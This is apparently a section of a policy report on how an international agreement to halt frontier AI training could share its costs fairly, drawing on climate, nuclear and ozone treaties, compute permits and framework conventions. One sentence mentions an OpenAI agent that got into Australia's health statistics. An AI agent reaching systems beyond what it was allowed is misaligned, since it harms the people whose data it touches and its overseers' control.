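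Governments' support for a halt depends heavily on what they expect to lose. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century of development within a decade, if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF estimates that AI would make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger after ten years. A government that believes the World Bank will find it very hard to vote for a halt unless it is convinced that existing models can deliver most of the gains.

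## Who should bear the cost of restraint

Even if every government supported a halt in frontier AI, companies would have to cancel projects, someone would have to pay for inspections, and everyone would lose the benefits that better models might have brought. Climate agreements deliberately divide the burdens of restraint unequally, and several groups now want to apply their principle of differentiated responsibilities to AI.

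### What different groups are asking for

*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that two coalitions from developing countries asked governments to adopt the climate principle just before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met, in Geneva in July 2026. The Global Digital Justice Forum, with 45 member organisations, and the Global South Alliance, with 26, want richer countries to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South would lead. They argue that a few companies capture most of the value of AI, while rules on trade, tax and intellectual property put developing countries at a disadvantage, according to *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (CADE, 2026).

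*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, comes closer to applying the principle to dangerous AI. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Chinese research institutes, and one of its two leaders is from the University of Cambridge. Under its framework, a country's duties would depend on its level of development, technical capacity and "governance foundation". The leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise them.

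The framework has no method for weighing the three measures against each other. This matters most for China, which would have some of the heaviest duties in the world based on its technical capacity but could ask for lighter ones based on its level of development, as it has in climate talks.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants similar help but does not invoke the climate principle. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for a global fund for AI, mandatory sharing of technology, an equal voice in setting policy, and freedom for each country to regulate in its own way. The Centre also wants governments to treat AI training data as a national resource.

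| Group | What rich or leading countries would owe | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Control of frontier risks, plus finance and technology for poorer countries | Joint suspension of hazardous research in an emergency |
| Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | Money for AI that the South leads | A moratorium on AI that threatens human rights, such as remote biometric recognition |
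| South Centre | Finance, technology and training | None specified |

All of these groups want poorer countries to have more AI, and none proposes a cap on frontier training. Their demands are compatible with a halt if the AI they want stays below the halt's limits, but negotiators would be wrong to count them as supporters.

The claim that richer countries should pay also needs a justification. Dunya News reported that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked at the UN in September who benefits from AI, who bears its risks and who is accountable when it does harm. The answers depend on which of the five grounds for unequal climate duties is applied, and some of those grounds suit AI much better than others.

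### Responsibility for creating the risk

The leading countries are responsible for AI in the way that old industrial countries are responsible for warming only if their past work has harmed or endangered other people. Harm is harder to show for AI than for emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide that factories emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but if every AI developer stopped work tomorrow, past training would do further damage only through what people did with the existing models.

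The civil-society coalitions Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance would disagree. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists badly paid work, minerals, land, energy and water that AI companies take from poorer countries. The UN trade and development body's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (UNCTAD, 2025) gives similar examples, including damage from mining and poor conditions in hardware factories. These harms are real, but they would be just as bad if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. Particular companies owe better wages or a clean-up to particular workers and towns, and a halt to frontier training would provide neither.

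Job losses are weaker evidence that rich countries have harmed poor ones. The World Bank finds that automation threatens jobs more in high-income countries than in developing ones (Kulkarni, 2026). That may change, since UNCTAD warns that AI could erode the advantage poorer countries get from low wages.

AI's past carbon emissions do harm people in the same way as other emissions. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Joel Christoph of Harvard Kennedy School, cites an estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. At the world's average carbon intensity, that comes to roughly half a per cent of fossil carbon dioxide emissions, much of it unrelated to AI. The climate agreements already cover these emissions, so an AI agreement needs no separate principle for them.

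Developers are much more clearly responsible for the danger. The methods and model weights they have published make it easier for everyone to build more powerful systems, and nobody can withdraw them. This stock of knowledge is AI's closest equivalent to carbon in the atmosphere, although it also helps people design medicines. Developers also cannot plead ignorance of the risks, as a Victorian factory owner could. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies continued to develop AI afterwards.

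A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done wrong, but he seems to owe pedestrians no damages, because he exposed them to a risk without injuring them. The same reasoning rules out most compensation for past AI development, such as a payment to Fiji for what OpenAI did in 2020. But a court can still ban the driver from driving, or order him to pay for a device that stops the car from starting when he has been drinking. Similarly, those who created the danger from AI should stop first and pay for the precautions. This supports the World Internet Conference's proposal that leading developers handle frontier risks.

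There is also a case for charging companies before countries, because harm from AI can be easier to trace than harm from emissions. A climate claimant has to divide the blame among nearly 200 states, but when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics, the company responsible was known. Ordinary liability law can handle cases like that, but not a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue or bankrupts the company responsible, so responsibility for AI has to consist mostly of taking precautions.

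### Benefit already gained

Countries that have profited from a dangerous activity may owe more even if nobody has been hurt yet, but only if one can tell which gains came from it. Those gains are easier to identify for AI than for fossil fuels, because the main beneficiaries are a fairly small number of companies. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of such investment, as António Guterres put it in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

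Investment, however, is made in the hope of a gain, so these figures show who expects to benefit rather than who already has. The Chinese figure also leaves out state support, which UNCTAD puts at $210 billion over a decade. And most of what companies have earned so far comes from products that threaten nobody, such as menu translation, which give them no special reason to compensate the world.

The argument is much stronger when it rests on what the leaders would gain from the agreement itself. Under a freeze, companies with models already above the limit could keep selling them, and no newcomer could train a rival. Something similar happened in the early years of Europe's carbon market, when governments gave most permits away and power companies raised their prices as if they had bought the permits.

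A charge on sales of models above the limit would recover part of this gain. A 2 per cent charge on $100 billion of annual sales would raise $2 billion a year, roughly twenty times the IAEA's target for technical aid. The charge would fall on what the owners gained from protection against competition, which they did nothing to earn, though they would object that they had trained their models legally and at great expense. It would also shrink as their models became obsolete.

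### Ability to pay

The argument that countries should contribute according to their ability to pay requires showing only that restraint is worth having and costs money, as inspecting data centres worldwide certainly would. Rich countries without frontier developers have the best grounds to object. Norway could ask why its taxpayers should fund inspections when companies in California and Hangzhou created the danger.

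One reason for Norway to contribute is that it would be protected too, and has as much to lose as anyone. The IAEA, which carries out nuclear inspections, already bases members' dues on a scale that takes account of income, and for decades it gave poorer members a discount on their share of the cost of safeguards. If those responsible pay for precautions at the leading companies, ability to pay is a sensible rule for the remaining common costs.

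It is harder to decide which obligations to reduce, and for which countries. Cai and Guan divide developing countries into four types, according to their AI capabilities and what they want from AI governance.

| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most members of the African Union | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | Southeast Asian countries | Adapting outside rules on safety and compliance |
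| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Control over their own technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific island states, Caribbean states | A place in regional and global frameworks |

Africa as a whole has about 260 data centres, according to a directory that Cai and Guan cite, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. These counts are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model, because a small server building counts the same as a giant campus. The directory lists only 369 in China, fewer than in Germany, although China has the world's second-largest stock of AI compute. The counts are better evidence of how little computing infrastructure Africa has. The World Internet Conference says that, relative to income per head, AI chips often cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in rich countries.

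Differences among developing countries matter almost as much. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can afford to pay and want to build AI. India can build more than its income per head suggests, while Fiji can neither build nor pay much. A single list of developing countries, like the one that grew out of the 1992 climate convention, would give all four the same relief.

If that relief included a higher limit on training, it would mainly help the countries most likely to use the higher limit. Kyoto's exemptions had this flaw, and it could be worse with AI because, if each project is risky enough, one exempt project can leave most of the danger in place. Poorer countries should therefore get smaller bills, more time to set up regulators, and help with inspections, but the same limit on training as everyone else. Cai and Guan similarly recommend that countries with little capacity phase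 in their governance. That would work for reporting rules, but not for a ban that a foreign developer could escape by moving to a country where it had not yet taken effect.

### The right to development

Poorer countries have a further complaint if a limit on frontier AI would keep their people in poverty. Whether it would depends on how much of AI's benefit comes from the systems that the agreement would stop. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* suggests that much of the benefit comes from other systems. It argues that developing countries can benefit without building huge general-purpose models, as long as they adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and data. The bank favours "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Such tools already help with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson plans for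 teachers.

These uses resemble what Henry Shue called subsistence emissions, because people would suffer without them and a fair agreement should not restrict them. The draft superintelligence agreement would mostly leave them alone, since it permits existing models and small training runs. On this evidence, the right to development is a strong reason to protect the use of AI, but a much weaker reason to let each country build frontier models.

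A government could reply that a luxury today can become a necessity later. Many cheap tools depend on methods that developers first worked out on expensive models, and a future frontier model might design a better malaria vaccine. A delay would also do the most harm where people have the least other help. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that poorer states cannot provide health care or social security to the extent that rich ones can.

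This is a serious loss, and it grows with the length of the halt. Exemptions for medical AI would reduce it but not remove it, because nobody knows which discoveries would have come from a general-purpose model. The World Bank's evidence is about what countries can do with AI now, so it is of little use for judging a thirty-year halt.

### Compensation for a technology that might have killed its users

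The frontier AI project that a poor country gives up under a halt might have killed its own people. This weakens the case for others to compensate the country for its loss, because people don't expect payment for agreeing not to harm themselves.

To see how the danger affects the claim, suppose a state would gain 100 from a frontier project that also has some chance of causing a disaster in which its own people would lose 1,000. The project's expected value to the state is 100 minus 1,000 times the chance of disaster.

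| Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Value of the project to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | −100 |

The state's claim to compensation therefore shrinks as the danger grows, even though the danger is the reason for the agreement. At a 1 per cent risk, the state gives up something worth 90 to it. At 20 per cent, it is better off without the project, so it has no loss to be compensated for.

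International law may further weaken the claim to compensation, because people rarely receive compensation for obeying a duty they already had. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether international law already requires states to regulate AI of this kind. The answer depends partly on the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. The principle has fairly strong support in international law, but its exact meaning is less clear. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states are to apply it "according to their capabilities", so the duty of precaution may be lighter for poorer countries.

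One good reply is that a community can benefit from a common precaution and still deserve payment for bearing more than its share of the burden. If a town builds a dyke across one family's farm, the dyke protects the family too, but the town should pay for the land. A country with a high death rate from diseases that AI might help to cure could be in the family's position, because it would get the same protection as other countries but lose more by waiting.

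The other reply is that governments disagree about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent believes it is giving up 90. The powers that want the halt put the risk at 20 per cent and think that government is giving up nothing. If they insist on using their own estimate, they could reasonably pay for the difference. But every government would then have a reason to claim that it wasn't worried.

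Attempts to get payment for forgone wealth have mostly failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters spent decades asking for help with the income they would lose if the world burned less oil. The climate convention mentions their situation, but they never got a compensation fund. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to drill for the oil under part of Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and its president gave up the plan.

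The ozone treaty did better by compensating for a narrower set of costs. Its fund paid developing countries for the extra cost of replacing harmful chemicals, such as converting a factory's machines, so nobody had to estimate how rich those countries would have become with the old chemicals. The fund paid even though a thinner ozone layer would have given their own people skin cancer too. For AI, a similar fund could pay for adapting permitted models, for inspections, and for medical research that a halt had slowed.

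The amounts could still be large. The 4 per cent gain that the IMF expects for sub-Saharan Africa would be worth about $80 billion a year in an economy of roughly $2 trillion. If permitted AI could deliver three-quarters of that gain, a halt would cost the region around $20 billion a year, about twice the climate finance that all low-income countries received in 2024. The three-quarters figure is a guess, and each side in a negotiation would have good reason to choose a different one.

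A state can fairly ask to bear a smaller share of the cost, even when restraint might have saved its people, but not to be compensated for the full value of the AI it gave up. The case is strongest for poor countries that would lose most from slower medical progress, and weak for a rich country with a promising AI company.

### Equal shares and tradable permits

AI has no natural equivalent of the carbon budget for people to share equally, but an agreement could create one by capping the total compute developers may use for large training runs.

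Each person's share would be useless on its own. Suppose the cap allowed ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations each, which one H100 could perform in two minutes. A small country could pool all its citizens' shares and still be unable to train a model worth having. But it could sell the shares to someone able to use them, in which case equal shares in compute would become a claim to money.

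Christoph has proposed permits of this kind. A regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, based on the compute they use and signs of what the models can do. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold permits for what they used. Developers could trade permits, so the compute would go to whoever valued it most. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

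Independent evaluators would also give each developer a risk multiplier. Suppose a careful developer had a multiplier of 0.8 and a careless one had 1.5. To use 10 units of compute, the careful developer would need 8 permits and the careless one 15. Safety work would therefore save developers money directly. The multipliers would also loosen the cap, because if every developer earned 0.8, 50 permits would cover 62.5 units of compute.

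The multiplier seems the weakest part of the plan. Christoph compares it to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those rules treated many mortgage securities as nearly safe, partly because rating agencies had misjudged the risk. AI evaluators have less experience than those agencies had, and nobody can check estimates of a model's chance of causing a catastrophe against past catastrophes.

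Christoph's main precedent is Europe's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the fall. The carbon market could recover from a few years of loose limits, but if a loose AI cap allowed a training run that caused a catastrophe, there might be no chance to tighten it.

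*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a rival scheme that would cap the compute companies use to run models for consumers, but not the compute they use for training. The scheme is meant to improve efficiency, and the paper rejects a cap on all compute as too harsh on research. The narrower cap might save electricity, but it would do little about dangerous new models because it exempts the training that creates them.

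Under Christoph's plan, permits go to developers, and money from auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Poorer countries would benefit but would own no permits. Under equal shares, states would own the permits in proportion to their population, and developers would have to buy permits from them.

### A worked example with three states

An example with invented numbers shows how much money depends on this choice. States A, B and C together use 100 units of compute, and an agreement caps their total at 50.

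| State | Population | Compute used before the cap | Share by past use | Equal share per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 1,200 million | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 1,500 million | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | 3,000 million | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If shares follow past use, each state halves its compute and no state pays another. State A keeps 40 units because it used 80 before, so the rule rewards it for having been first.

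With equal shares, there is one unit for every 60 million people, and A gets 5. To get back to 40, A has to buy 35 units, which costs $35 billion at $1 billion a unit. If B and C sell down to the amounts they would have had under past use, B sells 11 units for $11 billion and C sells 24 for $24 billion. A pays about $117 per person, while B receives about $9 per person and C about $16.

Compute is distributed the same way under both rules, with 40 units in A, 9 in B and 1 in C, so equal shares change only who pays. B and C could also keep more of their permits and build up their own industries, which would leave A with less compute.

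A would be very unlikely to agree to pay this much at once, but negotiators could phase it in. In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, suggested that carbon allowances should start from past emissions and move gradually to equal shares per person. Halfway through such a transition, A would have 22.5 units, B 14.5 and C 13. A would need to buy 17.5 more for $17.5 billion, with $5.5 billion going to B and $12 billion to C.

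These payments would be fair only if everyone has an equal claim to compute. People plausibly have an equal claim to the atmosphere because nobody made it. Companies made the chips, however, so A could object that it was being asked to buy back its own property. The best reply is that A would be buying permission to impose a risk on B and C, whose people have as much right to be safe as its own. But then the permits would let A pay to endanger others, and some dangers are too great to allow in exchange for money.

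### Why some limits cannot be for sale

Carbon trading works because it does not matter who emits a tonne. If A buys a permit from C, A emits more, C emits less, and the planet warms by the same amount. Christoph concedes that compute is different. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and its danger depends on what a developer does with it.

Suppose a single training run of 30 units could produce a catastrophic system. With equal shares and no trading, A has 5 units, B has 20 and C has 25, so no state has enough compute for the run. Once A buys its 35 units, it has 40 and can start the run, even though the total is still 50 and every state has obeyed the cap. B and C could also get enough compute by pooling their 45 units. Giving A its 40 units based on past use would be no safer.

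The agreement would therefore need a separate limit on single runs, and no state could buy an exemption from it. If that limit were 10 units, A could still use all 40 of its units on smaller runs. American regulators have combined tradable permits with fixed limits before. From 1995, power plants could trade permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain over wide areas, but buying permits did not exempt a plant from the air-quality standards that protected people nearby.

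Governments already tend to regulate AI one training run at a time. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 10²⁶ FLOP has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and only a few companies can train at that scale, once or twice a year. A regulator could examine each of these few runs without a market.

A limit on single training runs needs a careful definition of a run. Christoph warns that developers could split their work to stay below a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the first large training run, because measuring again after each later adjustment is impractical. That is reasonable for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but under a ban, a developer could train a model up to the limit and then go on training it in further steps. A ban would have to count all the compute the developer had used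 on the model.

States should not be allowed to save permits for later either, although Europe's carbon market lets companies do so. A tonne of carbon emitted in three years will do about as much damage as a tonne emitted today, but if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a unit of compute used in three years will achieve as much as 27 units today. For the same reason, the limit on single runs would have to fall as methods improved.

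Under a strict limit, poorer countries' income could also conflict with everyone's safety. If A could no longer do its largest runs, it might want only 25 units instead of 40. With B and C still using 10 between them, the three states would need only 35 of the 50 units allowed, and the price of a permit would fall towards zero. B and C would lose nearly all of their $35 billion, so they would have a financial reason to vote for a looser limit. Dues based on income would avoid this problem, because poorer countries would get the same help however few dangerous runs took place.

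## Agreements that combine both models

An agreement can set the same limit on dangerous AI training for every country and still require richer countries to pay more for enforcement. Negotiators therefore don't have to choose between the nuclear and climate templates. The NPT mainly restricts what states may do, and the climate agreements mainly determine how much each state should contribute, so most of their provisions are compatible.

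### One ban and unequal duties

In a combined design, every party would accept a ban on the most dangerous activity from the day it joined, with no exemption for countries that already have frontier AI. The duties to pay, report and build up regulators would vary with a country's means.

| Part of the agreement | Who owes what | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most dangerous training | The same for every party | NPT, without its exemption for five states |
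| Inspections | Every party with large data centres, including the leaders | IAEA safeguards |
| Payment | More from richer countries | Climate finance |
| Reporting and domestic regulation | At once for the leaders, in stages for others | Climate agreements |
| Access to permitted AI | A right for all who comply, with paid help for poorer countries | NPT Article IV and climate finance |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Every exporter of advanced chips | Nuclear export controls |

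The two models differ on what happens when promised help does not arrive. Under the UNFCCC, a developing country may then do less, but under the NPT it is still expected to forgo nuclear weapons. The ban in an AI agreement has to follow the NPT rule, because a late payment does not justify a training run that might cause a catastrophe. If a country underpaid, the agreement could instead cut the compute that its companies may use for permitted training until it caught up. This would work better than having poorer countries withhold their reports, which would hardly affect the leading states. The leading states would dislike the penalty, but it would pose little risk to those that intended to pay.

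The templates also treat technology differently. Climate negotiators want clean equipment to spread as widely as possible, while nuclear suppliers hold back anything that could help build a bomb. A combined agreement would need both policies, and someone would have to revise which AI technology to share and which to withhold as models improved.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has combined a common ban with unequal duties since 1987. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. At first, rich countries only had to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. The parties later agreed to a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. The treaty now has 198 parties, and its UN office, the Ozone Secretariat,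 reported in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

Every party has to give up the same chemicals, but developing countries get more time.

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 2015 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs | Near-complete phase-out by 2020 | Near-complete phase-out by 2030 |
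| HFCs, later substitutes | Mostly an 85 per cent cut by 2036 | A cut of 80 to 85 per cent by 2045–2047 |

Under the original terms described in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay the controls for ten years, provided it stayed within that limit. The limit was about a quarter of what the average American used in 1986, so poorer countries had room to increase their use. China and India, with a combined population of nearly 1.9 billion, could legally have used about 560,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the world's CFC use at the time.

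China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed to pay. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of compliance. Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, and the money must be additional to other aid.

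If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can report that it is unable to comply. The parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and nobody can start proceedings against it in the meantime. The climate convention has a similar condition but no such procedure.

The fund had paid out about $900 million to more than 110 countries by the time developing countries' first limits took effect in 1999, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. Its budget was $573 million for 2003–2005, CSRwire reported, and just under $1 billion for 2024–2026, its largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. Even the 2024–2026 budget is only about $330 million a year, a quarter of one per cent of the climate finance the OECD counted for 2024.

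Donors have recently become less generous. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, although their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The leftover money suggests the fund has been spending more slowly than planned, so the shortfall may matter less than it seems.

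Donors and recipients have equal power over the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls this "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". This voting rule would suit an AI fund because neither group could dictate terms to the other. Using it to set the training limit would be riskier, since either group could keep an outdated limit in place. An AI agreement could require a majority of each group to loosen the limit but only a simple majority of all members to tighten it.

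The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Under *Article 4*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs. The rules aimed to bring more countries in and to keep production from moving to countries without limits. According to the trade specialist Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

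It is also hard to tell whether money or trade limits did more to bring in China and India. They joined after the fund was created but before the export ban would have cut off their supplies, so the dates fit either explanation. An AI agreement that copied only one of the two measures might leave out the more effective one.

### What carries over to AI

The trade limits probably carry over best, because advanced chips have few makers. The ozone treaty also had a rule worth copying, which exempted countries outside the treaty from the trade bans if they proved that they obeyed its limits on the chemicals. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its use of the chemicals without becoming a party, partly to protect its exports. An AI agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation even more, because of TSMC's chip factories, but China would object to Taiwan signing as a state.

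The ten-year delay would not work for the ban. A delay was tolerable for CFCs because the damage added up gradually, and a few more years of CFC use in Indian refrigerators could not destroy the ozone layer on its own. If five developing countries each hosted one frontier AI project during a ten-year delay, and each project carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

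A cap during the delay would not help much either. The 0.3-kilogram ceiling on CFCs worked because a kilogram did the same damage in 1999 as in 1989. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run of fixed size would achieve as much in ten years as one nearly 60,000 times larger does today. Countries could still safely be given ten years to set up a regulator or start paying full dues.

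Finding substitutes is a harder problem. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, so factory owners lost very little once the fund had paid for their new machines. An older AI model can replace a frontier model for translation or routine medical screening, but perhaps not for discovering new drugs. For some uses, there may be no safe equivalent of a banned model for a fund to buy.

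HFCs, used as substitutes under the ozone treaty, do not harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut them too. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Permitted AI models would need the same kind of review, since a model that looks harmless now may become dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it.

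Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check. Scientists can measure ozone-depleting chemicals in the air without relying on governments' reports. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Measurements do not resolve every discrepancy, and in November 2026 the parties were still discussing why measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, exceeded the reported amounts. An AI agreement could borrow the Montreal Protocol's payments and timetables, but it would need inspections closer to those of the IAEA because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure.

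### A framework convention with protocols

The Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer and share research but did not limit any chemical. A treaty of this kind is called a framework convention. It sets goals and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, with protocols that could cover subjects such as access to AI, sharing the income from it, military use and concentration of power.

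They would start with a protocol on safety, which sorts AI systems by their risk to the world.

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | National licences under common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in one joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Ban until better safety methods exist |

A political council would set the boundaries between these levels, with advice from a scientific commission. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite as an example the standard for nuclear plants, where the chance of severe damage to the reactor core must typically be below 1 in 10,000 a year. If scientists disagreed about an AI system, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. That rule could matter more than the boundaries, because the most advanced projects would probably be banned if the commission counted the common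 expert estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction as reasonable.

The proposal avoids the NPT's two classes of states, because no country could build the riskiest permitted systems alone. It also allows for nearly every equity claim. Poorer countries could seek access and income through their own protocols, and a say through the convention's conference and council. The main omission is a formula for sharing the costs of the laboratory and the inspectors, although equity is among the suggested principles.

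The order of the protocols also matters. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that promises to share AI's gains are easier to obtain before those gains exist. They put the safety protocol first, perhaps starting with a small core group, while work on the others proceeds in parallel. If poorer countries joined the safety protocol before the funding was agreed, they would give up their leverage too early, as NPT members did in 1995. The leading states could avoid this by binding themselves at once and asking everyone else to join when the fund opened. The most dangerous projects would then stop before the funding negotiations ended.

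Slowness is a serious weakness. Thirty months passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and 67 between the UNFCCC and Kyoto. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the same hardware would do about 16 times as much after 30 months and about 460 times as much after 67. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which contains no limits on frontier training, took roughly two years to negotiate, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

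In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a hybrid agreement with a wide scope that, to save time, already contains specific duties on matters where states agree. These might include a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States do not yet agree on a limit on frontier training, so the hybrid would introduce some safety rules sooner, but probably not the most important one.

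### Many institutions instead of one

Klein and Patrick (2024) doubt that one treaty could do all this. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, they expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. Each could have its own members, so if a rivalry blocked one body, the others could still function.

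The most useful part of Klein and Patrick's work is its discussion of two models for access to AI. One is Gavi, a partnership that helps poorer countries buy vaccines without asking for restraint in return. The other is Article IV of the NPT, under which access to nuclear technology depends on safeguards. Klein and Patrick expect access to AI to fall between the two, with moderate conditions. They also warn that strict Western conditions could drive countries to China, a problem nuclear suppliers largely avoided because buyers had few alternatives.

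One proposed model for claims to payment is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, under which companies that profit from a country's plants or other genetic resources share the benefits with that country. Under a similar rule, AI companies could pay countries for the data they collect there, although governments have not agreed that a country owns its data as it owns its plants.

Klein and Patrick distinguish access to AI from influence over it, since a country can receive plenty of AI and still have no part in governing it. Their plan does not settle who would get a say, because small groups of rich democracies would write some of the standards and then try to spread them. They cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Banks tend to avoid the countries it blacklists, so its standards affect governments that had no part in writing them.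 An AI blacklist could work just as well, and would invite the same complaint from governments that had no say in its standards.

This arrangement could start sooner than any treaty, since several of its parts already exist. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the UN's new forum to link rules with access and technical capacity, but over several years. Scientific reports and training programmes can begin at once, whereas a ban on dangerous AI training needs someone with the authority to impose it. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that overlapping institutions leave gaps and let governments choose the forum they like best.

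Having one body limit AI and another distribute its benefits also weakens the bargain, because a country that accepts the limits has no obvious remedy if the benefits fail to appear. A regime complex could deliver the benefits in a combined agreement, but the agreement itself would have to tie them to the limits.

### An AI Paris Agreement

Each government could also write its own AI pledge, as it does for emissions. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* identifies wide participation as the attraction of this approach, but notes that the United States and China may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on carbon.

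Letting countries write their own pledges satisfies poorer countries' claim to a lighter burden better than either of the other designs. A poor country could promise very little, which would address the fear, also noted in the article, that limits would stop it from catching up. But the leading countries could promise very little too. The Paris model has no fixed rule for who pays what, and it gives poorer countries no way to make the leading countries strengthen a weak pledge.

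Perlo cited the climate talks as a warning because they took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. He urged governments to begin talks on binding AI limits at their next summit and to draft the text before the risks became certain. That seems wise even if no government will sign yet, because one that wanted an agreement after a serious accident could start from a finished draft.

An AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement could probably take effect quickly because it would demand so little, and Paris itself took effect within a year of its adoption. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision at COP31, credited the climate pledges with real progress, noting that some projections before Paris had pointed to more than 4°C of warming. Such partial success is worth having for the climate because every tonne of emissions avoided helps,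 but it would be worth much less for AI if one broken pledge could lead to a catastrophe.

Pledges would work better for duties that a country can safely perform late. A government might promise to open an AI safety office by 2028, publish its accident reports or train 200 inspectors, and other countries could help it if it fell behind.
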